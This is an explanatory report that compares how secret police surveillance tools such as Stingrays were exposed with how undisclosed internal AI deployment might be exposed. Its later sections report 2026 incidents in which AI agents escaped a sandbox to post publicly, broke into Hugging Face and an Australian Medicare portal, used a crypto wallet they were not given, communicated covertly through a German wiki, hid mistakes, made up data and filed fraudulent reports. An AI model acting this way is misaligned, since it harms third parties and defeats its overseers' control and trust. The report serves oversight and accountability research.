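# How secret state surveillance tools were exposed, and what could reveal undisclosed AI use inside AI companies

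## What was kept secret, and what internal AI use means

Police forces and intelligence agencies have often used a surveillance tool for years before courts, legislators or the public learned of it. Most of the well-documented cases are American, and one of the clearest is an arrest in Milwaukee. On 28 October 2013, police there found Damian Patrick, who had broken the terms of his parole, in the passenger seat of a parked car with a gun in plain view. They had one warrant to arrest him and another to locate his phone. The second warrant said the phone company would send a signal to the handset and give the result to the police. The officers instead used a cell-site simulator, and nobody had told the judge who issued the warrant. This device, often called a Stingray after one brand, imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it and its operator can identify and locate them.

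Patrick, whose criminal record barred him from having a gun, pleaded guilty in federal court but kept the right to challenge the arrest on appeal. The police reports contained little that could help him. One officer wrote that police had "obtained information from an unknown source", a phrase that made lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union suspicious, according to the ACLU's *New Evidence Shows Milwaukee Police Hide Stingray Usage From Courts and Defense*. The privacy activist Mike Katz-Lacabe had used a public-records request to obtain a list of 579 Milwaukee investigations that involved the device, and the lawyers found an entry in it that matched Patrick's arrest. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, presented this evidence to the appeals court in a brief. In a two-sentence letter to Patrick's lawyer, the federal prosecutors Haanstad and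 Domaszek (2016) confirmed that police had used the device.

The admission did not help Patrick. Judge Easterbrook (2016), in *United States of America v. Damian Patrick*, wrote for the majority that police had a valid arrest warrant and found Patrick in a public place, so he could not get the gun excluded by challenging how they had found him. Chief Judge Diane Wood dissented because, in her view, the government appeared to have deliberately concealed the device from the issuing judge, the trial court, the defence and the appeals court.

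AI companies now use their own models for much of their work, and outsiders know about that use mainly from what the companies choose to publish. This report is about whether the kinds of evidence that exposed secret surveillance could also expose a powerful AI model that a company uses internally and has not disclosed.

### How a cell-site simulator works

Every mobile subscriber has a permanent number, the International Mobile Subscriber Identity or IMSI. The network gives each phone a temporary number, and replaces it from time to time, to make it harder for strangers to track people by the permanent one. Engineers usually call cell-site simulators "IMSI-catchers" because they recover the permanent number. *Detecting IMSI-Catchers by Characterizing Identity Exposing Messages in Cellular Traffic* (Tucker, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) breaks this process into two steps.

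The operator has to get the phone to connect to the fake mast. Phones generally connect to the mast with the strongest signal, so the operator can stand close to the target or transmit at higher power than the real masts nearby. A more aggressive operator can jam the usual frequencies, which forces phones to search for a new connection.

Once a phone has connected, the device extracts its permanent number by exploiting a gap in the design of mobile networks. A genuine mast that does not recognise a phone's temporary number may ask for the permanent one before the phone and network have proved their identities to each other. A fake mast with no link to any phone company can therefore make the same request, and the phone will send the number. Tucker and colleagues counted 53 messages in the technical standards that can expose the permanent number this way. Some request it directly, while others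 make the phone delete its temporary number, so that it has to send the permanent one the next time it connects. The newest 5G networks conceal the permanent number, but an attacker can push a phone back onto 4G, where the method still works.

If the police know the number of the phone they want, the simulator collects numbers until it finds that phone, then follows only that phone's signal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Policy Guidance*, issued in September 2015, states that the device gives only relative signal strength and general direction, so the operator has to take readings from several places to close in on the phone. If the police know the person but not the phone, they can collect numbers at several places the suspect goes and look for the one that recurs.

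Either way, the device collects data from bystanders, even when the operator is careful, because it cannot tell the target's phone from anyone else's until the phones have identified themselves. An FBI supervisor acknowledged this in a 2011 affidavit in the tax-fraud case against Daniel Rigmaiden. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, the supervisor said such devices tend to pick up information from all nearby phones that use a given provider, "including those of innocent, non-target devices". Bystanders may also lose service for a while. The Justice Department's policy tells federal agents to warn judges about both effects. When agents are looking for a known phone, the policy also tells them to delete the data as soon as they locate the phone, and at least once a day. When they are trying to identify an unknown phone, they must delete the data within 30 days.

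Those rules and the policy's ban on collecting the content of calls and messages came two years after Patrick's arrest, and Wood saw no reason to think that either governed a city police force. Wood wrote that a Stingray with certain software can intercept that content, and nobody in the case had established how Milwaukee had set up its own.

### Capability, use and extent

Secrecy about a tool can cover its capability (that such a thing is possible), its use (that somebody is applying it to real people) or its extent (how often, against whom, and what data it takes). These are separate secrets, though people tend to conflate them. For nearly twenty years, some of these facts about the cell-site simulator were public while others were still secret.

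The capability was never much of a secret among specialists. In April 1995 a federal magistrate judge in California published an order about a "cellular telephone digital analyzer", a device for detecting suspects' phones (Edwards 1995, *Matter of Application of US*). EPIC lists the order among the cases related to the Stingray. Edwards had rejected the first application because it did not make clear what the device was or who would operate it. The German manufacturer Rohde & Schwarz presented an IMSI-catcher in Munich in 1996, according to the media scholar Lisa Parks in *Rise of the IMSI Catcher*, and the Harris Corporation registered the StingRay trademark in 2001. In 2010 the security researcher Kristin Paget built a version for $1,500 and intercepted a few dozen calls in front of an audience at DefCon, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The Associated Press covered the demonstration (Robertson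 2010, *Hacker builds $1,500 cell-phone tapping device*).

Three years after that demonstration, Milwaukee officers were still writing "unknown source". Their department had signed a secrecy agreement with the FBI eleven weeks before the arrest. *Your Secret Stingray's No Secret Anymore* (Pell and Soghoian, 2014) found that American agencies were still treating almost everything about the technology, including its name, as a protected "source and method".

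Knowing that police could find a phone this way was little help to a defendant. A lawyer who had heard Paget's talk would still have had no grounds for claiming that police had used the method to find a particular client's phone. Judges could also be unaware that it had been used in a case before them. Wood described Patrick's as the first federal appeals case to discuss a cell-site simulator, but the same court had decided a case in 2007 that involved one, apparently without realising it. The ACLU cites a 2013 Justice Department reply to a records request as the source for the simulator's use in the 2007 case.

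The extent of use is even harder to establish. The Milwaukee list showed how often one police department had used the tool, but not how many bystanders' phones had connected to it. The list also revealed the individual use, although one might expect individual uses to be discovered first and lead to evidence of the extent.

Even what the devices could do was publicly known only in outline. Tucker and colleagues report that legal and contractual obstacles have kept researchers from obtaining and examining commercial devices, so academic work relies on home-made versions and the published standards. EFF's technical primer *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2018) qualifies its subtitle, about how IMSI-catchers exploit phone networks, with "(Probably)".

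### What counts as internal deployment

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest existing capability. The company that trains one can use it for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, before selling it, while selling it, or without ever selling it. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators have no independent way to determine which internal systems exist, what they can do, or how companies use them. Every layer of secrecy that surrounded the Stingray could also surround internal AI use.

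Researchers disagree about what "internal deployment" covers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper use nearly the same definition but add that the system must be doing actual work, which excludes tools still being built.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it carries out "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. These tasks include AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining the core systems. The paper rejects the condition of exclusivity, so a model can count even if customers can also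 buy it. It proposes a separate term, "unreleased models", for models that a company keeps to itself.

The choice of definition can affect whether OpenAI's use of Codex, a coding agent it sells, counts as internal deployment. In 2026 OpenAI stated that its research team had used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Charnock and colleagues would count this as internal deployment because debugging a training run is machine-learning engineering. Under the more common exclusivity definition it does not count, at least if the team used a version already on sale, which OpenAI's statement leaves open.

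Exclusivity also means that using a model stops counting as internal deployment once the model is released. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. An engineer who used it for the same job the evening before release and again the next morning would have taken part in internal deployment only the first time.

Kwon and Casper do not stick closely to their own definition. Their opening example is Claude Code, which Anthropic sells, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Claude's active role in designing "the next Claude". The example may still fit the definition if "system" is used as Stix and colleagues use it, to include the prompts and databases around a model. On that reading, Claude Code connected to Anthropic's private code is a system that no customer can use. But the same reading would cover nearly any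 in-house use of a commercial model linked to company files, so the word "exclusively" in the definition would rule out very little.

The privileged-tasks definition can also leave out AI systems that only their developer uses. Meta used TestGen-LLM, which writes software tests, only in-house, for Instagram and Facebook. Better tests for a photo-sharing app do not obviously shape Meta's AI research. Kwon and Casper also worry about companies using capable models to analyse their users' behavioural data and make products more engaging, which is not on the list of privileged tasks either. Charnock and colleagues answer that a model available only to its developer will very probably do privileged tasks anyway, which seems right for the most capable models.

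Since the subject here is secrecy, a broader sense than either is more useful. Internal deployment will mean using an AI model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company also sells it. "Unreleased model" will keep the meaning that Charnock and colleagues give it. Kwon and Casper point out that two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use "deploy" to mean making a model available to a third party and cover internal use in separate provisions.

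Companies can keep different things secret about sold and unreleased models. Outsiders can find out a good deal about what a sold model can do, but they cannot see what work the company gives it, what access it has or how closely anyone supervises it. In this respect, a sold model is roughly like the Stingray after Paget's talk. With an unreleased model, the capability may be secret too. A customer's tests could reveal a dangerous skill in a sold model, but they would not show that the company was using the same model to debug the training of the next one.

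Internal deployment need not be undisclosed, either. A deployment is undisclosed when it is hidden from the people or bodies who would normally check it, and OpenAI itself announced the Codex work. That announcement made the use public, but Charnock and colleagues would have companies also report its extent, such as how long their models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

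### Four facts about each exposure

To compare exposures as different as a court filing and a leak, it helps to record the same four facts about each: the date of the first known use, the date of the first solid public evidence of it, how that evidence emerged, and what stayed hidden afterwards. The exposure lag is the time between the two dates.

In Patrick's case, the use dates from 28 October 2013. The prosecutors wrote their letter on 23 March 2016, and it entered the court's public file on 5 April, so the lag was about two years and five months. One could argue for an earlier end date because the ACLU had already matched the arrest to the Milwaukee list, but that match was only a strong inference until the government confirmed it. For the device in general, EPIC dates the FBI's use to 1995 or earlier. A newly released document can always push the first known use further back, so most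 lags are minimums.

The disclosure came through a public-records request, which produced the list, and a court case, which gave somebody a reason to search it and the government a reason to answer. Wood wanted to send the case back to the trial court to establish how police had configured the simulator and whether it had taken anything from Patrick's phone besides its location. The majority affirmed the conviction instead, and those details stayed hidden.

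## How contracts and court filings kept surveillance secret

The Milwaukee police were one of dozens of American agencies that signed secrecy agreements with the FBI about cell-site simulators. Baltimore's agreement, from July 2011, is the earliest in the Center for Human Rights and Privacy's *Non-Disclosure Agreements Between FBI and Local Law Enforcement for StingRay*. The FBI used a standard text for these agreements. The New York Civil Liberties Union sued and obtained the first complete copy to become public, which the FBI had sent to the sheriff's office of Erie County, New York, in June 2012.

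### From the purchase to the courtroom

A cell-site simulator transmits over the airwaves, so its manufacturer needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American radio regulator. The FCC licensed the Harris Corporation, which made the Stingray, on the condition that state and local police sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with the FBI before acquiring or using the equipment. Police therefore agreed to secrecy without any particular case in mind. The ACLU explains that when a department asked Harris for a device, Harris notified the FBI, which required the department to sign before it could buy. In Erie County, the FBI wanted signatures from both a representative of the office and the officers who would operate the device.

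Under the FBI's *Acquisition of Wireless Collection Equipment/Technology and Non-Disclosure Obligations* (2012), the Erie County sheriff's office accepted eleven conditions. In plain words, it promised to:

1. use the device only with legal authority, for public safety or criminal investigations;
2. follow federal law, and take sole liability for any breach even if the FBI had approved the sale;
3. have only operators who met the FBI's training standards;
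4. coordinate with the FBI before using the device, so that the two agencies' operations would not clash;
5. tell the public nothing about the device, its manuals or its capabilities, where "the public" included every person and agency outside law enforcement;
6. get the FBI's written approval before sharing such information with another police or government agency;
7. get the FBI's written approval before giving any information about the device in a court case, beyond the results it had produced, and warn the FBI if a prosecutor or court was thinking of making such information public;
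8. seek dismissal of a case, if the FBI asked, when the alternative was to reveal something that could compromise the device;
9. send the FBI a copy of any court order to disclose information about the device;
10. keep quiet about having bought or used it, to the press, to other police forces and to other government agencies;
11. tell the FBI at once about any public-records request, or any demand from a court, legislature or administrative body, so that the FBI could try to prevent disclosure.

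The first four are ordinary terms for lending out powerful equipment. The other seven govern who may know about it, and the one on court cases probably did the most to keep judges uninformed. It covered search warrants and their supporting affidavits, grand jury hearings, trial testimony, appeals and discovery (the stage at which one side must give relevant evidence to the other). It even covered replies to court orders to disclose.

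In effect, the FBI could approve or refuse the wording that police put before a judge. But police needed a letter of approval from the FBI only if they went beyond the "evidentiary results". MuckRock's *Full disclosure at last* points out that they could avoid asking by reporting just the result, such as that a suspect was in a particular building, and leaving out how they knew.

The FBI's power to have a case dismissed was indirect, because neither the FBI nor a sheriff runs county prosecutions. Under the agreement, the FBI expected police who had no real influence over the prosecutor to identify the prosecutor's office so that it could be included too. According to The Century Foundation's *5 Things We Learned from Erie County’s Stingray Surveillance Ruling*, prosecutors in some states did drop charges or offer lesser pleas to avoid disclosing facts about Stingrays. That does not establish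 that the FBI asked for each of these deals. A dropped charge also ended the argument about the device before a judge could rule on it, so the next defendant had no ruling to cite.

### Who did not know

Prosecutors sometimes didn't know about the surveillance either. In Baltimore, the police hid their use of the device from prosecutors as well as judges, according to Privacy SOS. A prosecutor who didn't know the device had been used could tell a court in good faith that there was nothing to disclose. The FBI's terms also required the police to report any prosecutor who was considering disclosure.

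Police often asked judges for a familiar order called a "pen register," which is meant for collecting call logs and does not require probable cause, the standard for a search warrant. They then used a simulator to find a phone under that order. The Century Foundation's *What’s Behind the FBI’s Obsessive Stingray Secrecy* reports that the Erie County police rarely sought a court's permission at all. In Sarasota, Florida, the police did apply, but they removed the applications and orders from the court and kept them at the police station, so a search of the court's files would not have found them. The ACLU calls this practice illegal.

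Defendants received the evidence against them but were not told how investigators had obtained it. Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side*, published in January 2018, describes several federal cases in which defence lawyers grew suspicious and asked. Prosecutors usually called the request speculation or a "fishing expedition" and would neither confirm nor deny whether surveillance had been used. One Texas lawyer, whose client was charged with selling synthetic marijuana, told the court that the voluminous evidence he had received did not show how the investigation began. He suspected intelligence surveillance. The prosecutors replied that he had not offered "a scintilla of evidence" that any such intercepts existed. Robert Litt, a former general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, defends requiring defendants to offer some evidence, arguing that a criminal trial is meant to decide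 guilt and that defendants should not use it to mount a general challenge to surveillance. But a defendant usually cannot offer that evidence without the information that the government is withholding.

The agreement made no exception for legislators either. The police could not publicise the device to other government agencies, and they had to call the FBI about a legislature's question just as they did about a journalist's. Press reports led the House oversight committee to begin its investigation in April 2015, nearly four years after Baltimore signed. The committee then got copies of some of the agreements, as FedScoop's *‘Stingray’ technology use needs better guidelines, House committee says* reports.

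### Parallel construction

When police leave the device out of the paperwork, they still have to explain how they found the suspect. They usually do this through parallel construction, which means obtaining evidence a second time by an ordinary route so that they don't have to reveal its secret origin. Human Rights Watch found that the FBI had written this into some of its simulator agreements, which directed local police to use "additional and independent investigative means and methods".

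*Arizona v. Wakil* shows the steps. Without a warrant, federal agents installed a location tracker on a rental car that Wakil was using. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) then asked for a "whisper stop", in which federal agents tell local police which vehicle to stop and leave them to find their own legal reason. The police used an improper attachment to the windshield as their reason. An Arizona state court convicted Wakil, who had no way of knowing then about the DEA's request. It emerged only later, from DEA records in a federal case in California. By then, the Supreme Court had held that tracking a car in this way requires a warrant. Wakil went back to the Arizona court, and in November 2014 a judge overturned the conviction because of the illegal tracking. The judge rejected the prosecution's argument that the windshield had given the police an independent basis for the stop.

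Agents have reason to hope that this argument will work, though. American courts normally exclude evidence that the police obtained unlawfully, along with whatever it led to. They make an exception if the police also reached the evidence by a genuinely independent route. The Supreme Court also held in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that an officer who sees a traffic violation may stop the car whatever the real motive. In a California drug case in 2013, a federal prosecutor told the judge, Elizabeth Laporte, that re-creating a finding by a second technique fell under the independent-route exception, even if the first search had been illegal. Laporte replied that deliberately hiding the first search from the court would trouble her. Human Rights Watch infers that the government relies on this theory generally, but the government has not published its reasoning.

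Courts often accept a ruse when they learn of it. In 2007 a federal appeals court approved one in which agents had staged a traffic accident and then the theft of the suspect's car to conceal DEA surveillance. Exposing a ruse might therefore not have helped every defendant, but parallel construction denied all of them the chance to have a judge rule on it.

Court records and DEA training materials confirm that the practice exists. Human Rights Watch reviewed records from 95 criminal cases and found dozens of published court opinions about such stops, the earliest concerning stops in Indiana and Illinois in 1985. The DEA training materials, which a journalist obtained through a records request, use the term "parallel construction" and describe it as a way to shield information "that might otherwise be discoverable".

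Human Rights Watch concludes, largely from the statements of a handful of officials, that officials use it "frequently and possibly even daily". An anonymous senior DEA official told Reuters that agents used it every day. Arthur Rizer, a former prosecutor who had worked in the DEA unit that passes secret tips to other agencies, called prosecutions based on those tips "a daily affair". Litt said it was used in a small minority of criminal cases. These statements are compatible, because the United States has so many prosecutions that a practice used every day can still affect only a small share of them.

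Nobody outside the government can say how many defendants went to prison without learning that a secret tool had led police to them, and the published opinions do not settle the question. They must understate the number of pretextual stops, since most defendants plead guilty before a judge writes an opinion and the government does not appear to think it has to admit that a stop was a pretext. But some of the stops in those opinions protected a human informant rather than a surveillance tool, and in many the government admitted the pretext during the case.

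### The argument for secrecy

In the letter to Erie County, the FBI said it needed secrecy because suspects would take countermeasures if they learned what the equipment could do. Those countermeasures could endanger officers and leave the technology "essentially useless" for future investigations. Gizmodo quoted James Comey, then FBI director, as saying he did not want "the bad guys" to learn how the FBI might find them.

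This argument has some merit, since a fugitive who knows that police can locate a switched-on phone may switch it off. But by 2012 this had been public knowledge for years. Secrecy would be easier to justify for technical details, such as which phones a device fails to catch. The FBI censored Minnesota's copy of the agreement before its release. The Center for Human Rights and Privacy compared the censored and full versions and found that the missing passages had nothing to do with the equipment's technical details or capabilities. They were mostly the terms that kept information from the public, the press and the courts, including the one about dismissing cases.

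The FBI's prediction has not held up well either. In May 2020, after years of news coverage, lawsuits and a congressional report, the FBI was still providing its own simulators to local police and calling their capabilities sensitive.

The main reply to the evasion argument is that police can tell a judge about a device without telling the suspect. They normally apply for a warrant without the suspect present, and a court can seal the papers. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge hold closed hearings on classified evidence and order the government to give the defence a censored copy or a summary. The FBI marked its simulator papers "law enforcement sensitive", a lower label than classified, so it is hard to see why they needed more protection from judges than classified material gets. The Justice Department seems to have partly accepted this, since its 2015 policy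 told federal agents to explain the device's effects when they applied to a court.

Sealed review has three weaknesses. It does little for a defendant whose lawyer sees too little to challenge the method, so Human Rights Watch wants judges to guarantee defence lawyers enough access to do so. It can also be used for concealment. The same DEA training materials recommend combining the 1980 procedure with parallel construction to keep classified information out of discovery. Finally, a judge can't review a method without being told that it exists. The FBI's agreement barred police from telling the judge without permission, and the need to keep suspects from learning to evade the device does not explain that restriction.

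### How police conceal tools now

In 2016 the House committee recommended replacing the agreements with ones that would require "clarity and candor to the court". Harris later stopped selling simulators to local police, who turned to other suppliers, including one that resells devices made by the Canadian firm Octasic. In 2021 the ACLU asked the FBI whether it still imposed secrecy on purchases, and had to sue to get an answer. The records from after 2018 contained no sign of NDAs for departments buying their own devices, but they showed that departments had to accept one to use the FBI's devices.

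An FBI email of May 2020 lists the terms for one such request. The local agency had to contact the FBI immediately if anyone asked for information about the help it received, and the FBI would use "all appropriate legal means" to limit testimony about the technology. The agency could use the device's findings "for lead purposes only", and never as primary evidence in an affidavit, hearing or trial. As a condition of getting help, it also had to carry out parallel construction, confirming the target's location by independent methods that a court would admit. These terms were in one respect stricter than the Erie County agreement, which had let police present the device's results in court as long as they kept quiet about the device.

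*Cops Play Hide and Seek About Using Spy Tech to Avoid Scrutiny* (Gullo and Schwartz, 2026), written for EFF, describes how police now similarly conceal their use of automated licence plate readers, cameras that record the plates of passing cars. Much of the current dispute is about cameras from one company, Flock. In November 2025 the sheriff's office of Wapello County, Iowa, which has four Flock cameras, wrote a policy instructing deputies in capital letters not to mention the readers to people they stop. Deputies were also to leave the readers out of reports and complaints "unless absolutely necessary", and in that case to write that they had used "county resources". They were to treat a camera's hit as intelligence and verify it themselves. 404 Media published part of the policy in *‘DO NOT MENTION ALPR USAGE’*.

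The county's sheriff, Don Phillips, gave the usual reason, that criminals would learn to get around the system. He added that there is no need to mention the camera because deputies check every plate themselves. EFF suspects that police keep quiet about the technology for another reason, to avoid attention at a time when some cities have covered their cameras and others are cancelling their use.

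A warning from a police intelligence centre in the Houston area gives EFF's reading some support. The centre, whose members include FBI and immigration officers, told police to be "as vague as permissible" when recording their reasons for a Flock search, because the public could get the search records through records requests. The centre also raised the possibility of retaliation against officers but gave no evidence for it, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’*.

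Police had earlier gone to greater extremes to hide their use of IMSI-catchers, as Schneier (2026) recalls in *Police Are Hiding Their Use of Flock Surveillance Cameras*. Under the Wapello County policy, deputies should answer truthfully if a lawyer asks them directly about the cameras, which the FBI's agreement would not have allowed without written approval. But the lawyer has to think to ask, and the phrase "county resources" doesn't indicate that a camera was involved.

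### Why the secrecy held

Few people knew enough to reveal anything. In a department with a simulator, they were mainly the officers who ran it and the officials who had bought it, and the agreement kept them from telling even neighboring police forces. A small group is easier to keep quiet, and it includes fewer people who might notice a misleading report or affidavit.

Disclosing the device also carried risks for police. The FBI's agreement set no fine, but a department that told a court too much could have to drop the prosecution, possibly of someone it had spent months trying to catch. Because it had obtained the device only by promising secrecy, it might also reasonably have worried about getting the next one. An officer who stayed vague risked very little by comparison, at least until a judge or defence lawyer began to ask questions.

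Whether they asked depended largely on the story in the file. A stop for something attached to a windshield is ordinary and easy to believe, and Wakil's conviction stood until records surfaced in another court. The ACLU's lawyers noticed that the Milwaukee officer who wrote "unknown source" had given no story.

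## AI models used only inside the companies that build them

AI companies don't need an agreement like the FBI's to keep quiet about a model that only their own staff use. Customers, competitors and the press all examine a model on sale, but Kwon and Casper point out that internal use doesn't produce the signals that come from this scrutiny. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on company statements. But in the summer of 2026 some internal models got into other organisations' computers, and outsiders sometimes noticed before the AI company had said anything.

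### What the models do

More figures are available for writing code than for any other use. Anthropic has reported that its staff wrote eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, cites these figures in *Under the Radar* (July 2026). They don't separate models on sale from unreleased ones, so they can't be used to estimate how much an unreleased model adds.

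In 2026, Anthropic chose to disclose more about one model, Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", which could cover anything from tidying documentation to planning the next training run. They also cite the company's own figure of a fourfold average rise in productivity among staff who used the model. Before releasing Mythos, Anthropic published the model's benchmark results and reported a jump in its cyber capabilities.

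Internal models also run experiments. In about May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of them had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) adds that staff had limited use of this model, which can work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI tried it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it devised a better schedule for reducing the size of the adjustments to the small model during training.

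Companies use some models to help train others. OpenAI uses AI graders to score what its models do in training, and a model tends to repeat whatever the grader rewards. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a grader that marked some of another model's answers correct even though that model had obtained its data by bypassing a website's access controls. Companies can also have models write training data. Charnock and colleagues think companies could safely disclose this in a short public summary and give the details to trusted outsiders.

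### Access and safeguards

Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests. They also filter the models' output and give customers access through an interface that logs and limits their use. Kwon and Casper report that staff inside the company often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Staff with the right permissions can rewrite its standing instructions. Companies accept this partly because the users are employees rather than anonymous customers.

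OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company tests models for hacking ability with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the models can do. A company can still closely monitor a model whose refusals it has removed. But after the incidents of 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations, so some of that activity must have gone unmonitored before.

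### How far ahead they are

The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the models available only to company staff were about two months ahead of the best public ones, but it gives no method or data for the figure. It attributes the gap to the weeks engineers spend on a model after training, when they teach it to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it on important tasks. The institute's example is OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later.

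The four months are how long OpenAI took to release o3, while a lead is how far a model outperforms everything that outsiders can use. If a developer holds back a model for four months but a competitor releases an equally good one after two, the lead lasts only two months. Both figures could therefore be right, but the o3 case is not evidence for the estimate. Outsiders also knew about o3 during the wait, because OpenAI had announced it.

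Other known delays vary a good deal. GPT-4's was six months. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was still internal about two months after OpenAI announced the result, and OpenAI must have been running it for some time before that. Safety decisions can lengthen these delays. In late August 2026, OpenAI was delaying its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By mid-October, Astra was OpenAI's flagship product.

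Two months is therefore a plausible guess at an average, but it could be far off for any particular model. The estimate dates from early 2026, and the institute thinks the gap is probably widening, because companies have begun giving new models to selected cyber defenders before other outsiders. An internal model is not necessarily bigger than the public ones. The research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI never meant to release, was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models.

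### The disclosures of summer 2026

OpenAI chose to publish its account of the long-running model on 20 July, but some of the model's work had already become public by accident. Staff had told the model to post its contest result only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then posted its entry on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. OpenAI paused internal use of its model because of incidents like this one, and later restored limited access with closer monitoring.

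On the day that account appeared, OpenAI's investigators traced a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to the company's agents. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. The agents had been taking a hacking test, and many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They searched online for the answers and ended up running their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

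In August OpenAI attributed most of the attack to an internal-only model, Internal Model 1. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that writes about AI risk, objected that the public had not known Internal Model 1 existed. OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the attack on its premises over six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta announced that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

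In another case, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki as a message board. The researchers had gone looking for AI agents on the internet after the Hugging Face attack. In an account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, they say they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, what kinds of software might let a visitor leave text through the request that browsers use to fetch a page. The answers included early wikis. Reuters broke the story in early September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. The company did not immediately give further details, according to Calcalistech. It remains unclear whether the agents ran on an internal model or a public one.

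### The 19 published cases

After the wiki story, OpenAI said that its disclosure practices "need to expand". On 16 September it published six more cases and announced a new reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). All six came from training or evaluation. In some, models hid mistakes or made up data. The models were unreleased, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

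By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October. Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose those until months later. OpenAI chose how to disclose each case, though it set up the page only after the Hugging Face attack.

Four of the 19 were new that week. All four dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. Whether that model counts as internal or public depends on the date, because three days later Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI had revealed GPT-5.6 Sol and was restricting early access to it.

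### The Medicare breach

The June breach of an Australian government website has the fullest public record, because a senator asked for the correspondence and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of it in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from those papers. On 18 June, American time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It got in, read public and non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI later told the government it had found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

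OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 98 days after it happened. He said that OpenAI had used "an internal model", according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Days later OpenAI apologised and confirmed that the model was internal-only and lacked the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

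The company told the victim about the breach, and the victim's government then disclosed it publicly. Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, so it might have become public even if the government had said nothing.

It is less clear that this was internal deployment. Albanese said that OpenAI's research team had used the model to research medicine spending, which sounds like real work. But OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in "internal training and evaluation", and a research question in a training run may be only an exercise. The same doubt applies to the Hugging Face attack and to most of the 19 cases. These incidents are strong evidence that companies have capable unreleased models that sometimes misbehave, but weaker evidence of what the companies use them for. The case of 6 October is an exception,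 because the model was doing real work as a grader of other models when it tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an OpenAI evaluation.

### Why secrecy could matter

An employee could misuse an internal model, especially a version that refuses no requests. Kwon and Casper point out that someone with the right permissions could redirect a model towards harmful ends, either deliberately or through a badly written instruction. The America First Policy Institute worries most about foreign nationals, who it says make up more than half of the researchers at the top companies. It gives no example of an employee using an unreleased model for an attack, and the danger it describes doesn't depend on nationality.

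The institute also argues that if a foreign government stole a model that American agencies had never seen, that government would have better hacking tools than the people defending American infrastructure. Secrecy may give some protection, since a thief has to know that the model exists. But it also keeps defenders from preparing, and makes it easy for companies to build models that government controls don't cover. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A reportedly leaked copy of the order names only those two. The institute cites reports that later that month Anthropic finished training a successor to Mythos, which the order did not cover.

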